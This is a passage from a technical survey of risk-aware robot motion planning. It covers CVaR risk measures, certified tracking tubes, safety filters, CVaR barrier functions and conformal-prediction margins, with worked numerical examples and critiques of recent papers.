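For the delivery, the nested calculation gives zero for each road and then zero for the trip. Majumdar and Pavone recommend this form and report that under mild conditions every time-consistent measure has it, but they concede that the result is harder to interpret. The nested form can also be extremely cautious. If a crash requires three independent unlikely events in a row, each with probability 5%, its probability is one in 8,000, but a nested CVaR at the 5% level treats it as certain.

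Nesting also makes the risk harder to estimate. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, note that error bounds for nested CVaR grow by a factor of $1/\alpha$ with each step, or 100,000 over five steps at the 10% level. They apply CVaR only to the robot's uncertainty about its present state, then add up the expected costs of successive steps as usual. This keeps decisions consistent and lets existing planners run with a changed cost. However, it does not control the tail of the total cost, and it can understate a mission's overall risk when bad steps tend to occur together.

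The experiments compared ordinary, nested and per-step planners in four simulated tasks, with 500 episodes for each. In a pursuit task, dangerous areas gave a reward of 10 points with probability 90% and a penalty of 90 points otherwise, so their average was zero and an ordinary planner had no reason to avoid them. The per-step measure cut the time in these areas from 4.03 steps per episode to 0.04. In a task that required pushing an object past an obstacle, it cut collisions from 2.79 to 1.66 per episode, but the robot reached its goal in only 33% of episodes instead of 64%. The nested version of the same planner had 2.18 collisions per episode and reached the goal in 71% of episodes, so the extra caution of the per-step measure greatly reduced the robot's success rate in this task.

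### How much depends on the forecast

A planner calculates risk from its forecast distribution, so the result matches the real risk on the street only as far as that distribution is right. *RCSP* states explicitly that its theoretical results hold under the planner's own models of how obstacles move. The calculated risk also depends on how many futures the planner samples. If a child runs into the road in one future out of 1,000, a planner that draws 200 independent futures will miss the event in 82% of its cycles, and one that draws ten will miss it in 99%.

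The designer's choice of risk level can change which plan is best, as it did for the car approaching pedestrians. Events beyond the planning horizon do not affect the score unless the planner adds a separate condition for the final state. The roundabout vehicle planned 0.8 seconds ahead, or about 2.2 metres at its target speed.

A planner has to act on some forecast, and the risk measure affects what it does with it. In the doorway example, the mean and the CVaR led to opposite decisions from the same ten futures. But a risk measure can also make an uncertain forecast look precise. In the roundabout results, a controller that minimised tail risk under a slightly outdated forecast still collided in about half of its runs. The dual form gives CVaR some protection against misjudged probabilities, though none against missing outcomes.

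Beklaryan and colleagues answer the objection more directly by allowing for errors in the predicted positions. Their guarantee holds only if the true distribution lies within $\varepsilon$ of the forecast, and they say the values of $\varepsilon$ they chose by experiment do not ensure this. They suggest measuring the errors of past predictions and setting $\varepsilon$ from those. Past errors can also provide risk bounds without an assumed distribution, provided that new situations resemble the old ones.

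## Combining certificates with risk measures

A risk-aware planner accounts for what pedestrians and other traffic may do, but it usually assumes that the robot will carry out the chosen plan. A certificate can justify that assumption because it bounds how the robot can move under any disturbance, such as a gust of wind, up to a stated size. The certificate doesn't predict whether a cyclist will turn, so the planner still needs to forecast other traffic.

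The split also reflects what engineers can measure. They can often defend a bound on a robot's disturbances because they can load the robot, test its brakes and measure how far a gust pushes it, but they cannot defend a similar bound on a crowd's behavior. Researchers combine certificates and risk measures in three main ways: they widen the planner's obstacles by a certified tracking error, pass the planner's command through a safety filter, or build the risk measure into the certificate.

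### Widening the obstacles

Before the robot is deployed, engineers certify a tracking controller and obtain a bound on how far the robot can stray from its path. The planner adds this distance to the radius of every obstacle and then plans as if tracking were perfect. The controller then follows the planned path, keeping the robot within the bound.

Suppose disturbances push the robot sideways at up to 0.2 metres per second, the contraction rate is 2 per second and the overshoot factor is 1.5. The overshoot factor is the square root of the ratio $\overline{m}/\underline{m}$ in the tracking bound for contraction metrics, and it allows for errors that grow briefly before they shrink. Once the initial error has decayed, the robot stays within $1.5 \times 0.2/2 = 0.15$ metres of its path.

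A planner that limits the CVaR of the shortfall in clearance can account for tracking error by requiring 0.15 metres more room, without changing its forecasts or solver. Tracking error can add up to 0.15 metres to the shortfall in every sampled future. Because CVaR is translation invariant, adding 0.15 metres to every outcome raises the CVaR by exactly 0.15 metres. If the disturbance stays within its bound, the robot avoids a collision in every future in which the planned path clears the obstacles by at least 0.15 metres.

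Li, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking*, apply this idea to planners that use a simplified model of the machine, so the tracking error has to include the difference between the two models. They train a controller, a function $V$ of the tracking error $e$, and an ellipsoid $\{e : e^\top E e \le 1\}$ together, subject to

$$V(e) \ge 1 \ \Rightarrow\ \dot{V} < 0, \qquad V(e) \le 1 \ \Rightarrow\ e^\top E e \le 1,$$

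for every planner command and every disturbance within stated bounds. The left condition keeps the error from leaving the set where $V \le 1$, and the right one places that set inside the ellipsoid, which training makes as small as it can. As in the counterexample-guided training described earlier, the controller also imitates an expert, here a model predictive controller, and a satisfiability solver supplies the counterexamples. In use, the planner may only visit states around which the whole ellipsoid fits into free space.

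The proof covers the box of errors that the solver searched, to the solver's numerical precision. That is enough for a robot that starts inside the ellipsoid's inner set, provided the set lies within the box. The published algorithm returns its latest candidate when it runs out of training rounds, so engineers have to check that the solver verified the controller they received.

Other groups use the same construction for different errors and planners. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) enlarges each round obstacle by the largest expected error in the robot's estimated position and moves the outer walls inwards for the same reason. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) starts from a diffusion model whose paths the machine often cannot follow exactly. A small tracking network corrects the error, and a verifier computes an outer bound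 on the states the machine can reach around a given path. The paper shows such bounds for a drone with 12 state variables. The largest controller proofs described earlier had eight, but they covered a whole region, while each of these bounds covers one plan.

The bound can also impose conditions on the path. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026), the whole tube around the path must lie inside the region where the contraction condition holds, and the robot must start well inside the tube. For linear systems, the way the error evolves does not depend on the path. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) uses this to learn a single tube from samples and move it along whatever path the planner chooses.

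This design reduces the space the robot can use. A robot 70 centimetres wide has 20 centimetres to spare on each side in a 1.1-metre gap between a lamp post and a hedge, so a 15-centimetre margin fits. If the engineers raise the disturbance bound to 0.3 metres per second for a windy district, the margin grows to 22.5 centimetres and the planner can't route the robot through the gap. The margin stays the same in calm air because it has to cover the strongest permitted disturbance at every moment.

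### Filtering a risk-aware plan

A filter can instead act after the planner, as in RCSP, the navigation planner that passes its highest-scoring command through a safety filter. The filter's guarantee holds whatever command the planner proposes. A bad forecast may therefore make the robot slow or overly cautious, but it cannot make the robot hit anything that the filter models correctly.

Barrier filters need the least computation to run because they impose one condition on the current command. Schoellig and colleagues point out that a barrier function generally covers only some of the states that are actually safe, and that no general method exists for finding one for a nonlinear system.

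*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes the safe set directly. Let $\ell(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the nearest failure, negative once failure has occurred. The method calculates

$$D(x) = \inf_{w}\ \sup_{u}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(x(t)),$$

the smallest clearance the machine will ever have if it acts as well as possible against a disturbance $w$ that responds as badly as possible. States with $D(x) > 0$ are safe, and the calculation also yields the best evasive command at each state. For the braking robot, the unsafe states turn out to be those with a gap shorter than the stopping distance, which is the set engineers could derive by hand.

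A solver computes $D$ backwards from the failure set on a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) uses 101 × 281 × 181 points, or about 5.1 million, for a small simulated car whose state is only its position and heading. Adding three more variables with 100 points each would bring the total to more than five trillion.

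The usual reachability filter leaves the planner's commands unchanged while $D$ is positive and replaces them with evasive commands when $D$ reaches zero. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) explains that the filter waits because the evasive commands never let $D$ fall, so a robot that always followed them would be needlessly cautious. According to the same paper, reachability filters are less short-sighted than barrier filters because they look ahead over a horizon. The paper also describes newer versions that let $D$ fall while the robot is far from danger.

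A filter can safely wait until the last moment only if it acts continuously. Real controllers hold each command for a fraction of a second, and a machine can cross the boundary in that time. Borquez therefore computes a larger set, which contains every state from which the machine could reach the unsafe set within one step under the worst possible commands and disturbances. The filter takes over at the edge of this larger set. For example, if the braking robot travels at 4 metres per second, brakes or accelerates at up to 4 metres per second squared, and updates its command ten times a second, it could accelerate for one step. It would cover 0.42 metres, reach 4.4 metres per second and then need 2.42 metres to stop. The filter therefore has to take over at a gap of 2.84 metres rather than 2.

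In Borquez's simulations, this earlier takeover kept the car from hitting an obstacle that it hit under the ordinary filter. The proof fully covers the step before the filter acts. After that, it relies on the continuous-time result, even though the filter also holds each command for a full step. This doesn't matter for full braking, where the command stays the same, but a robot moving through a narrow gap may need corrections more than once per step.

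*Predictive* filters search at each step for a short trajectory that begins as close as possible to the proposed command, obeys every limit and ends in a small set where safety is easy to prove, such as standing still away from traffic. This avoids computing a large safe set. If the filter finds such a trajectory, the robot executes its first command. The rest remains available at the next step, so the robot always has a safe option if the model is correct. *Backup-plan* filters, also known as shields, simplify this by simulating one fixed manoeuvre. They accept a proposed command if, for example, full braking immediately afterwards would still stop the robot in time.

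| Filter | How it defines the safe states | Work before use | Work at each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | A function that engineers design or train | Finding a valid function | One small optimisation | Often excludes states that are safe |
| Reachability | The largest safe set, stored on a grid | Grows exponentially with the state variables | A look-up | Practical only for a few variables |
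| Predictive | A safe path leads to a small terminal set | Finding the small set | Optimising a trajectory | Slow or unreliable for nonlinear machines |
| Backup plan | One fixed manoeuvre is safe | Choosing the manoeuvre | One simulation | Excludes states that another manoeuvre would save |

All four have versions that allow for bounded disturbances. When any of them follows a risk-aware planner, though, the planner calculates the risk of a command the robot may never execute. Suppose the planner decides to pass in front of a slow cyclist because most sampled futures leave room, and the filter brakes halfway across. The robot is now stopped in the cyclist's path, and the planner never calculated the risk of stopping there. The planner could simulate the filter inside each sampled future, but it would then have to run the filter thousands of times per decision. Another option is to train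 the planner and the filter together, with the risk measure inside the filter.

### Putting the risk measure into the certificate

A barrier condition for every possible disturbance may be impossible to meet, and a condition on the average margin allows bad outcomes to hide behind good ones. Ahmadi, Xiong and Ames (2020), in *Risk-Averse Planning via CVaR Barrier Functions*, therefore impose the condition on the tail. Since a larger margin $h$ is safer, the relevant tail is the lowest fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, with average

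$$\underline{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha(h) = \max_z \Bigl\{ z - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(z-h,\,0)\bigr] \Bigr\}.$$

A CVaR barrier function satisfies, for some constant $\eta$ between 0 and 1,

$$\underline{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha\bigl(h(x_{k+1})\bigr) \ge \eta\, h(x_k).$$

The theorem follows by applying the condition repeatedly. After one step the tail average is at least $\eta h(x_0)$. Monotonicity and positive homogeneity let us apply the condition again, which gives a bound of $\eta^2 h(x_0)$ after two steps and $\eta^k h(x_0)$ after $k$. These bounds are never negative if the robot starts in the safe set. The result concerns the nested form of CVaR, so it doesn't give the probability of a collision on a trip. The condition does imply that, from a safe state, the chance of leaving the safe set at the next step is at most $\alpha$.

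Of the commands that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the original controller's. In Ahmadi and colleagues' example of a walking robot, a barrier based on the average margin let the robot into the unsafe area, while the CVaR version kept it out. Ahmadi and colleagues assume that the disturbance takes finitely many values, with known, unchanging probabilities that do not depend on the command. This excludes a pedestrian who reacts to the robot.

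The paper's optimisation problem also has a flaw, though it doesn't affect the theorem. The problem uses the formula for the upper tail, which averages the safest outcomes, and lets the solver choose $z$, so a large enough $z$ satisfies the constraint for any command. With the lower-tail formula above, any $z$ that satisfies the constraint proves the condition. For a linear machine with a linear $h$, the problem also becomes convex and so easier to solve than the paper's version.

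Running a CVaR barrier at every step takes time and keeps a car far from pedestrians. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed, 2025) instead uses an ordinary relaxed barrier filter most of the time. A monitor counts the steps on which the barrier condition holds by less than a chosen reserve $\delta$, and the budget is one such step in a window of five. One version of the monitor switches the car to the CVaR filter as soon as the budget is used up, and another waits until the solver also fails to find a command.

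Their theorem says that a window with at most $M$ bad steps out of $W$ ends in a safe state if it began in one, provided no step falls short by more than

$$\overline{\nu} = \frac{\mu^M(1-\mu^{W-M})}{1-\mu^M}\,\delta,$$

where $\mu$ is the factor by which the guaranteed margin shrinks in one step. The worst order puts all the bad steps last, where later good steps cannot make up for them. With their settings the cap is 3.8 times the reserve. The guarantee applies only at the ends of windows, and the margin may be negative in between. At 50 steps a second, which matches their cap, one worst-case step from the edge takes the car about 7.5 centimetres inside its 3-metre safety distance.

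They tested the controllers in 300 simulated runs with three pedestrians, whose measured positions could be wrong by up to 5 metres in each direction. A run succeeded if the car stayed more than 2.8 metres from everyone. The relaxed filter alone succeeded in 67% of runs, though it treated the noisy measurements as exact. Applying the CVaR filter at every step raised this to 98%, but the average minimum distance was 11.3 metres, almost twice the intended 5.8. The switching versions succeeded in 94% and 96% of runs, with average minimum distances of 7.1 and 8.3 metres. They also took about 25 milliseconds per step, compared with 56 for the permanent CVaR filter, so they would be fast enough for a controller that updates 20 times a second, while the permanent filter would be too slow.

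These results are less informative about CVaR than the filter's name suggests, because the program also requires each of its 100 sampled pairs of car and pedestrian positions to meet the CVaR limit. If every pair meets the limit, the average of the worst five does too, so the CVaR constraint is redundant as written and the filter plans for the worst sample. This may explain why it keeps the car so far from the pedestrian.

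*DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to set how cautiously a robot moves around obstacles. The network receives data on the robot, its goal and 20 moving obstacles at three moments. It outputs a proposed command and, for each obstacle, a tail fraction and an extra safety distance. A safety filter then solves a quadratic program to find the command closest to the proposed one that meets a CVaR barrier condition for the three nearest obstacles. Because the program is differentiable, training can adjust all the network's outputs according to what the robot did after filtering.

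Each obstacle goes straight with probability 60% or veers left or right with probability 20% each, with normally distributed noise around each behaviour. For normal noise, the lower-tail average is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, which is 2.06 for a 5% tail and 0.80 for a 50% tail. The filter requires this average to be non-negative for each of the three behaviours separately. This is stricter than a CVaR limit on the mixture, but it gives one linear constraint per behaviour and avoids a numerical search.

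The table shows how often each controller reached its goal in 500 simulated episodes.

| Controller | Reached the goal |
|---|---|
| CVaR barrier with a fixed tail fraction | 54.6% |
| Ordinary barrier filter | 57.0% |
| Reinforcement learning without a filter | 58.2% |
| The same network with a CVaR barrier filter added afterwards | 65.0% |
| BarrierNet, trained through a filter that ignores uncertainty | 83.2% |
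| DiffCVaR | 97.0% |

Training through the filter clearly worked better than adding it afterwards, but only part of the gain comes from the filter. In a separate comparison, DiffCVaR's network architecture reached the goal in 80.4% of episodes without a filter. Adding the filter with fixed tail fractions and a fixed distance raised this to 84.8%. Letting the network choose the distance raised it to 92.0%, and letting it also choose the tail fractions raised it to 97.0%. The fixed CVaR barrier in the table did slightly worse than the ordinary one, so the choice of risk measure mattered less than adjusting when to keep a larger distance.

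DiffCVaR also did better in conditions outside the training set. With 30 obstacles instead of 20, it reached the goal in 88.2% of episodes, against 48.2% for the network with a filter added afterwards. Its successful episodes took longer, averaging 16 seconds compared with 6 for the other network. The size of the slowdown under the training conditions is unclear, because the paper reports average times of both 6.9 and 14.4 seconds for what appears to be the same policy.

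The formal guarantee is much weaker than the experimental results. If each step fails with probability at most $p$, given that the robot has been safe so far, then $K$ steps all succeed with probability at least $(1-p)^K$. The experiments allowed a total tail fraction of 0.5 per step, so the bound for a 6.9-second trip of 69 steps is $0.5^{69}$, which is effectively zero. Wang and colleagues also derive a tighter bound, but if the network uses the full 0.5, that bound is still less than one in a million. A 95% guarantee over the same trip would need a tail fraction of about 0.07% per step.

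Three further conditions limit the guarantee. The controller received the true probabilities of each obstacle's behaviour from the simulator, the filter considered only the three nearest obstacles, and slack variables relaxed the constraints whenever no command could meet them. The 97% is therefore a result for this simulator, and very little of it follows from the theorem.

### A wall fifteen centimetres away

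The gap between a limit per step and the risk of a whole mission appears even in a system simple enough to calculate by hand. Let $x$ be a robot's distance to the right of its line in metres, and suppose that ten times a second

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + w_t,$$

where the $w_t$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. A wall runs parallel to the line at $x = 0.15$. The robot has no filter, and the model ignores the physical effect of hitting the wall.

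**Stability.** The long-run variance $s^2$ satisfies $s^2 = 0.81s^2 + 0.02^2$, so $s = 0.02/\sqrt{0.19}$, or about 4.6 centimetres. The loop is stable in mean square, meaning that its average squared deviation stays bounded. This shows that the controller works, but the calculation does not include the wall.

**Risk per step.** The CVaR of the deviation over the worst 5% of steps is 2.06 standard deviations, or about 9.5 centimetres. This is well below the limit of 15 centimetres, so the design meets a CVaR limit at each step. In those worst steps, the robot is on average still 5.5 centimetres from the wall.

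**Expected violations.** The wall is 3.27 standard deviations from the line, and a normal variable exceeds that with probability 0.054%. An hour has 36,000 steps, so the model predicts about 19 steps beyond the wall every hour. They form about 11 separate crossings, because a robot that is far out at one step tends to be far out at the next. This is consistent with the CVaR, which averages these 19 steps with the rest of the worst 1,800 each hour.

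**Worst case.** Suppose an engineer takes three standard deviations, 6 centimetres, as the largest possible disturbance. The deviation can then approach $0.06/(1-0.9) = 0.6$ metres, four times the distance to the wall, so the engineer rejects the design. Three maximum pushes in a row are enough to reach 16 centimetres from the line, but the 60-centimetre bound is far too cautious, because getting close to it would take dozens of maximum pushes in the same direction, which independent noise will practically never produce. The assumed maximum is also too low, because normal noise exceeds 6 centimetres in either direction about 97 times an hour.

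Of these results, the expected number of violations is closest to what an operator wants to know. To allow an average of one step beyond the wall in 1,000 hours, the probability per step has to fall to 1 in 36 million. That corresponds to 5.43 standard deviations, so the wall would have to be about 25 centimetres from the line.

This answer depends on the noise still being normally distributed that far from the mean. If its standard deviation is 2.2 centimetres instead of 2, the expected number rises from one to about 13. Events outside the model also add crossings. If a passing lorry's slipstream pushes the robot 30 centimetres once in 100 hours on average, the robot will cross the wall about ten times in 1,000 hours, and there is a 90% chance that this won't happen during a ten-hour test.

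A CVaR barrier filter would help only somewhat at the same tail fraction. At its most permissive setting, it would intervene whenever the robot is more than 12 centimetres off its line and cut the expected steps beyond the wall from 19 to about five an hour. To reach one such step in 1,000 hours through the CVaR limit alone, the designer would have to use a tail fraction of about 7 in 100 million. Only about one sample in 14 million would fall in that tail, so the result would again depend on the assumed shape of the distribution.

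### From one step to a whole mission

Designers can also apply the risk measure to the mission directly. Akella and colleagues observe that most risk-aware predictive controllers limit the risk at each point in time. They contrast these with a formulation that limits the CVaR of the largest violation along the whole trajectory. For the robot beside the wall, this means recording the largest deviation towards the wall in each hour and averaging it over the worst 5% of hours. The result is about 22 centimetres, more than twice the per-step value, and the design fails.

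The 5% in a figure such as "5% CVaR" can be a fraction of single steps, of whole missions, or, in the per-step method of Pariente and Indelman, of the states the robot may be in now. Anyone making a safety claim has to specify which one they mean.

A limit on risk over the whole mission is harder to compute, but converting it to a limit per step is often enough. The chance of at least one failure in $K$ steps is at most the sum of the chances of failure at each step. If a mission of 6,000 steps may fail with probability 0.6%, the designer can allow a one-in-a-million chance of failure per step. The sum overstates the risk when failures cluster, as they do at the wall.

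### Adding up the ways to fail

The same rule joins a certificate to a risk calculation. Suppose a planner accepts a trip if there is at most a 1% chance that an obstacle comes within the widened margin of the planned path. The margin relies on a bound on disturbances, and the engineers estimate a chance of at most 0.5% that some disturbance on the trip exceeds the bound. A collision requires at least one of these events, so

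$$P(\text{collision}) \le P(\text{obstacle too close}) + P(\text{bound fails}) \le 1\% + 0.5\% = 1.5\%.$$

The chance of at least one of the two events is at most 1.5%, whether or not they are independent. It is 1.5% if they never happen together and 1.495% if they are independent. If a storm both pushed the robot off course and drove pedestrians into its path, so that the bound failed only on trips where an obstacle also came too close, the chance would be 1%.

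The planner's risk and the controller's risk can be added only if both are measured over the same trip. A 1% risk per planning cycle can't be added to a 0.5% risk per trip, because a trip may contain thousands of cycles. The sum also has to include every event that could cause a failure. If the planner's risk is 1% per trip, the controller's is 0.5%, and the cameras miss an obstacle on 2% of trips, the bound is 3.5%, and a tighter proof about the controller can lower it by at most 0.5 percentage points. Engineers can compare the terms to see where further work would reduce the total most.

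Several recent methods produce a certificate with its own failure probability. In *Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the tube around the path contains the robot for the entire run with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and the planner tightens its constraints by the size of the tube. Because this guarantee covers the entire run, $\alpha$ can go into the sum unchanged. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) shows that, for any planner, such a margin can reduce planning with unknown dynamics to ordinary planning with an approximate model. Both methods compute their margins from past errors.

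*Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems* (2026) handles the planning constraints and the certificate in one calculation. Its margin depends on the noise, the quality of the learned contraction metric and controller, and an assumed limit on how much the test conditions differ from those that produced the data. The margin is therefore larger for a poorly trained controller, but still valid. The published experiments use the same margin at every step of the plan, which is simple but may leave the robot too little room early on.

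### When a hard limit and a risk limit conflict

Sometimes a filter rejects every command that a risk-aware planner considers acceptable. Engineers then have to decide which should prevail.

Supporters of hard limits can argue that small risks add up when a planner may trade clearance against progress. The robot makes ten such trades a second, and in the wall example a reasonable limit per step leads to 19 violations an hour. Errors in the forecast also affect a risk limit, but a hard limit on braking distance does not depend on the planner's estimate of how likely a child is to step out. A hard limit is also easier to test, because one violation within the stated assumptions proves that something is wrong, whereas any single accident is compatible with a 1% risk.

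The case against hard constraints is that they cannot always be met. Ahmadi and colleagues note that if the noise is unbounded, it may be impossible to keep a machine inside a set with certainty. Schoellig and colleagues add that strict limits can be too conservative to be useful. Sometimes a violation is already unavoidable. Suppose a child steps out 1.5 metres in front of a robot that is travelling at 4 metres per second and needs 2 metres to stop. No command satisfies the hard constraint, so the filter's program has no solution and returns no command, even though full braking would halve the impact speed to 2 metres per second. Akella and colleagues give this kind of situation as a good reason to define safety through CVaR, since the robot should at least keep an unavoidable violation small.

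A *soft constraint* permits a violation $\varepsilon$ and adds a penalty for it to the cost. Schoellig and colleagues explain that if the penalty is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and steep enough, a convex problem has exactly the same solution as with the hard constraint whenever the hard constraint can be met. The robot then violates the limit only if it has no alternative. A penalty on $\varepsilon^2$ alone lacks this property because it is almost zero for very small violations. The relaxed filter of Chang and colleagues uses a purely quadratic penalty, so it slightly violates the barrier condition whenever that condition restricts the car, even when a fully safe command exists.

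A hard limit should take priority over the risk measure when engineers can defend the bound it relies on, as they usually can for the machine's own brakes and motors. The risk measure then chooses among the commands that satisfy the limit, or picks the least harmful command if none does. This order is much less convincing when the bound concerns other people's behaviour. A limit that assumes a top walking speed no longer guarantees safety if someone runs, so the chance of that belongs in the sum of failure probabilities.

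Risk limits can be too flexible. Akella and colleagues describe an underground robot that can accept more risk when it finds no path within its usual limit. This may be right for a rescue, where delay also leads to deaths. A delivery robot with the same rule would take the most risk in the most crowded places, where its forecasts are least reliable, even though it could nearly always stop and wait.

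## What can be guaranteed from samples

The margins described so far depend on numbers such as the strongest gust or the spread of a pedestrian's next few steps. Engineers can estimate these numbers from recorded runs and attach a probability to the result. Most methods for doing so require enough runs, and future runs that resemble the recorded ones, but they don't require an exact model of the machine or an assumed distribution.

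### Split conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns past errors into a bound that the next error will respect with a chosen probability. In the usual "split" version, engineers compute the bound from data that played no part in training. Suppose they want to bound how far a robot strays from its planned path:

1. They fix the controller and choose a *score* for each run, here the largest deviation at any moment of the run.
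2. They record the scores of $n$ new runs, the *calibration* runs.
3. They sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest, with $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the failure probability they accept.
4. They use that score as the bound for the next run.

The proof assumes only that the runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the $n+1$ scores is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, so it is among the $k$ smallest with probability at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$.

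The formula for $k$ sets a minimum number of runs. Since $k$ cannot exceed the number of recorded scores, $n$ must be at least $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. A 95% bound therefore requires at least 19 calibration runs. With exactly 19, the bound is the largest score, and a twentieth run's score exceeds it with probability at most 1 in 20. A 99.99% bound requires at least 9,999 runs. With fewer runs than a bound requires, the standard rule sets it to infinity, as stated in *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025).

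The 95% applies to whole runs, because each score covers a whole run. It is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. If their 19 runs happened to be calm, the bound is too small and will fail more than 5% of the time. With 19 runs, about one calibration set in seven gives a bound whose true success rate is below 90% ($0.9^{19} = 0.135$).

The guarantee is also an average over situations. Suppose nine trips in ten are on quiet streets, where the bound holds 98.9% of the time, and the tenth is through a crowd, where it holds 60% of the time. The overall rate is the guaranteed 95%, but the bound fails on two out of five trips through the crowd.

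### Runs without a failure

Often engineers have only a count of successes. If a controller fails on each run with probability $p$, it gets through $n$ independent runs without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Any $p$ that makes this less than 5% is hard to reconcile with a clean record, so the 95% upper limit is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is very nearly 3. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate is at most about 1%. The 60 collision-free runs of the RCSP planner in narrow passages leave room for a collision rate of 4.9%. A limit of one in a million takes three million clean runs, and a limit of one crash per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a crash.

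A single failure raises the limit from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. If engineers then repair the controller, they must start counting again because it is a new controller. The runs also have to be independent, and 300 trips down the same empty street on one afternoon provide little evidence about other streets.

Engineers can use the same calculation to find how many runs they need for a conformal bound if they want confidence in the particular calibration set they drew. They set the bound at the largest recorded score and count any larger score as a failure.

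| The bound should hold on | Calibration runs, on average over calibration sets | Calibration runs, with 95% confidence in this set |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of runs | 19 | 59 |
| 99% of runs | 99 | 299 |
| 99.99% of runs | 9,999 | 29,956 |

### Certificates learned from trajectories

The zero-failure rule assumes that engineers chose what to test before running the tests. A certificate trained on a set of runs fits those runs by design, so the absence of violations among them proves much less. In *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020) record trajectories of a machine whose equations they do not know, and search for a function $V$ that satisfies the Lyapunov condition along all of them with some margin. The probability that $V$ fails on a new trajectory still shrinks roughly as $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of parameters in $V$ and $n$ is the number of recorded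 trajectories. A certificate with more parameters therefore needs proportionally more data.

Testing the finished certificate on new runs shows more directly how often it fails. For a simulated four-legged robot recovering from a shove, Boffi and colleagues trained on 50,000 trajectories and tested on 10,000 others. The median upper limit on the failure rate was 1.11%, at 99% confidence. With no violations, the limit would have been about 0.05%, so the learned functions did fail on some test trajectories. A failure here means that $V$ did not decrease as required at some step, and the robot did not necessarily fall over.

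Boffi and colleagues also show that if neighbouring trajectories stay close together and $V$ fails from only a small fraction of starting states, then $V$ falls at every state outside a ball around the goal, except near the edge of the region. But halving the radius of the ball takes $4^p$ times as many trajectories, where $p$ is the number of state variables. A pendulum, which has two, needs 16 times as many, and a machine with six needs 4,096 times as many. According to them, this exponential growth is unavoidable without assuming more structure.

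### Regions of attraction from extreme values

*SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) samples states instead of runs. Given a model of the machine and a candidate $V$, the goal is to check whether the largest value of $\dot{V}$ in a region is negative. A formal verifier would bound that value, whereas SCORE estimates it by running many random searches that climb towards high values of $\dot{V}$, dividing the results into blocks and keeping the highest value in each block.

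Extreme value theory describes the distribution of such maxima, much as the central limit theorem describes the distribution of averages. Under the paper's assumptions, the distribution has a finite upper endpoint at $\mu - \sigma/\xi$, where $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $\xi < 0$ are the fitted location, scale and shape. Resampling the blocks gives an upper confidence limit for this endpoint. If this confidence limit is below zero and the fit passes a statistical test, the method accepts the region. A small neighbourhood of the goal needs a separate analysis.

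On a two-variable oscillator, an exact algebraic proof certified 95% of the true region of attraction. SCORE certified 83% with the same $V$ at 99% confidence, and 37% with a simpler $V$ of its own. For a system with 500 state variables, it accepted a region within ten minutes, at a nominal confidence of 99.99%. The exact methods in the comparison had upper limits of between two and 20 variables.

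The 500-variable system is linear, however, and a standard matrix calculation can prove the stability of a linear system that large exactly. The test shows that the procedure can run on large systems, but not yet that it can certify a large nonlinear one. The estimate also becomes more sensitive to small errors in high dimensions. For an ordinary smooth peak, the theory gives $\xi = -2/N$ with $N$ variables, or $-0.004$ here. The endpoint is then $250\sigma$ above $\mu$, so a tiny error in $\xi$ moves it a long way.

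The stated confidence also assumes that the searches explored every high peak of $\dot{V}$. Zanotta and colleagues acknowledge that a finite number of search steps generally can't confirm this, and they call the result a conditional certificate. The faulty controller described earlier, which stalled 2.625 metres from its goal because of a narrow bump in its output, could pass if no search came near the bump.

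### Conformal margins in planners and filters

Controllers usually use a conformal bound as an extra margin. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard construction for a car near a pedestrian. A predictor forecasts the pedestrian's path, and the score is the largest distance between the forecast and the real path at any time. If $r$ is the conformal bound on this score, a tube of radius $r$ around the forecast contains the whole real path with probability at least $1-\alpha$. If the car must stay 0.8 metres from the pedestrian and $r$ is 0.5 metres, the planner keeps the car at least 1.3 metres from every predicted position.

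The score can also measure how far the machine's actual trajectory departs from the one its model predicts, as in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*. That paper's guarantee covers new planning tasks drawn from the same distribution as the calibration tasks.

For a barrier filter, the relevant error is in the machine's rate of change. Let $\hat{f}$ be the approximate model and let the score be the largest difference between the real and predicted $\dot{x}$ during a run. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, insert the conformal bound $r$ into the barrier and Lyapunov conditions:

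$$\nabla h \cdot \hat{f}(x,u) \ge -\kappa h(x) + r\|\nabla h\|, \qquad \nabla V \cdot \hat{f}(x,u) \le -cV(x) - r\|\nabla V\|.$$

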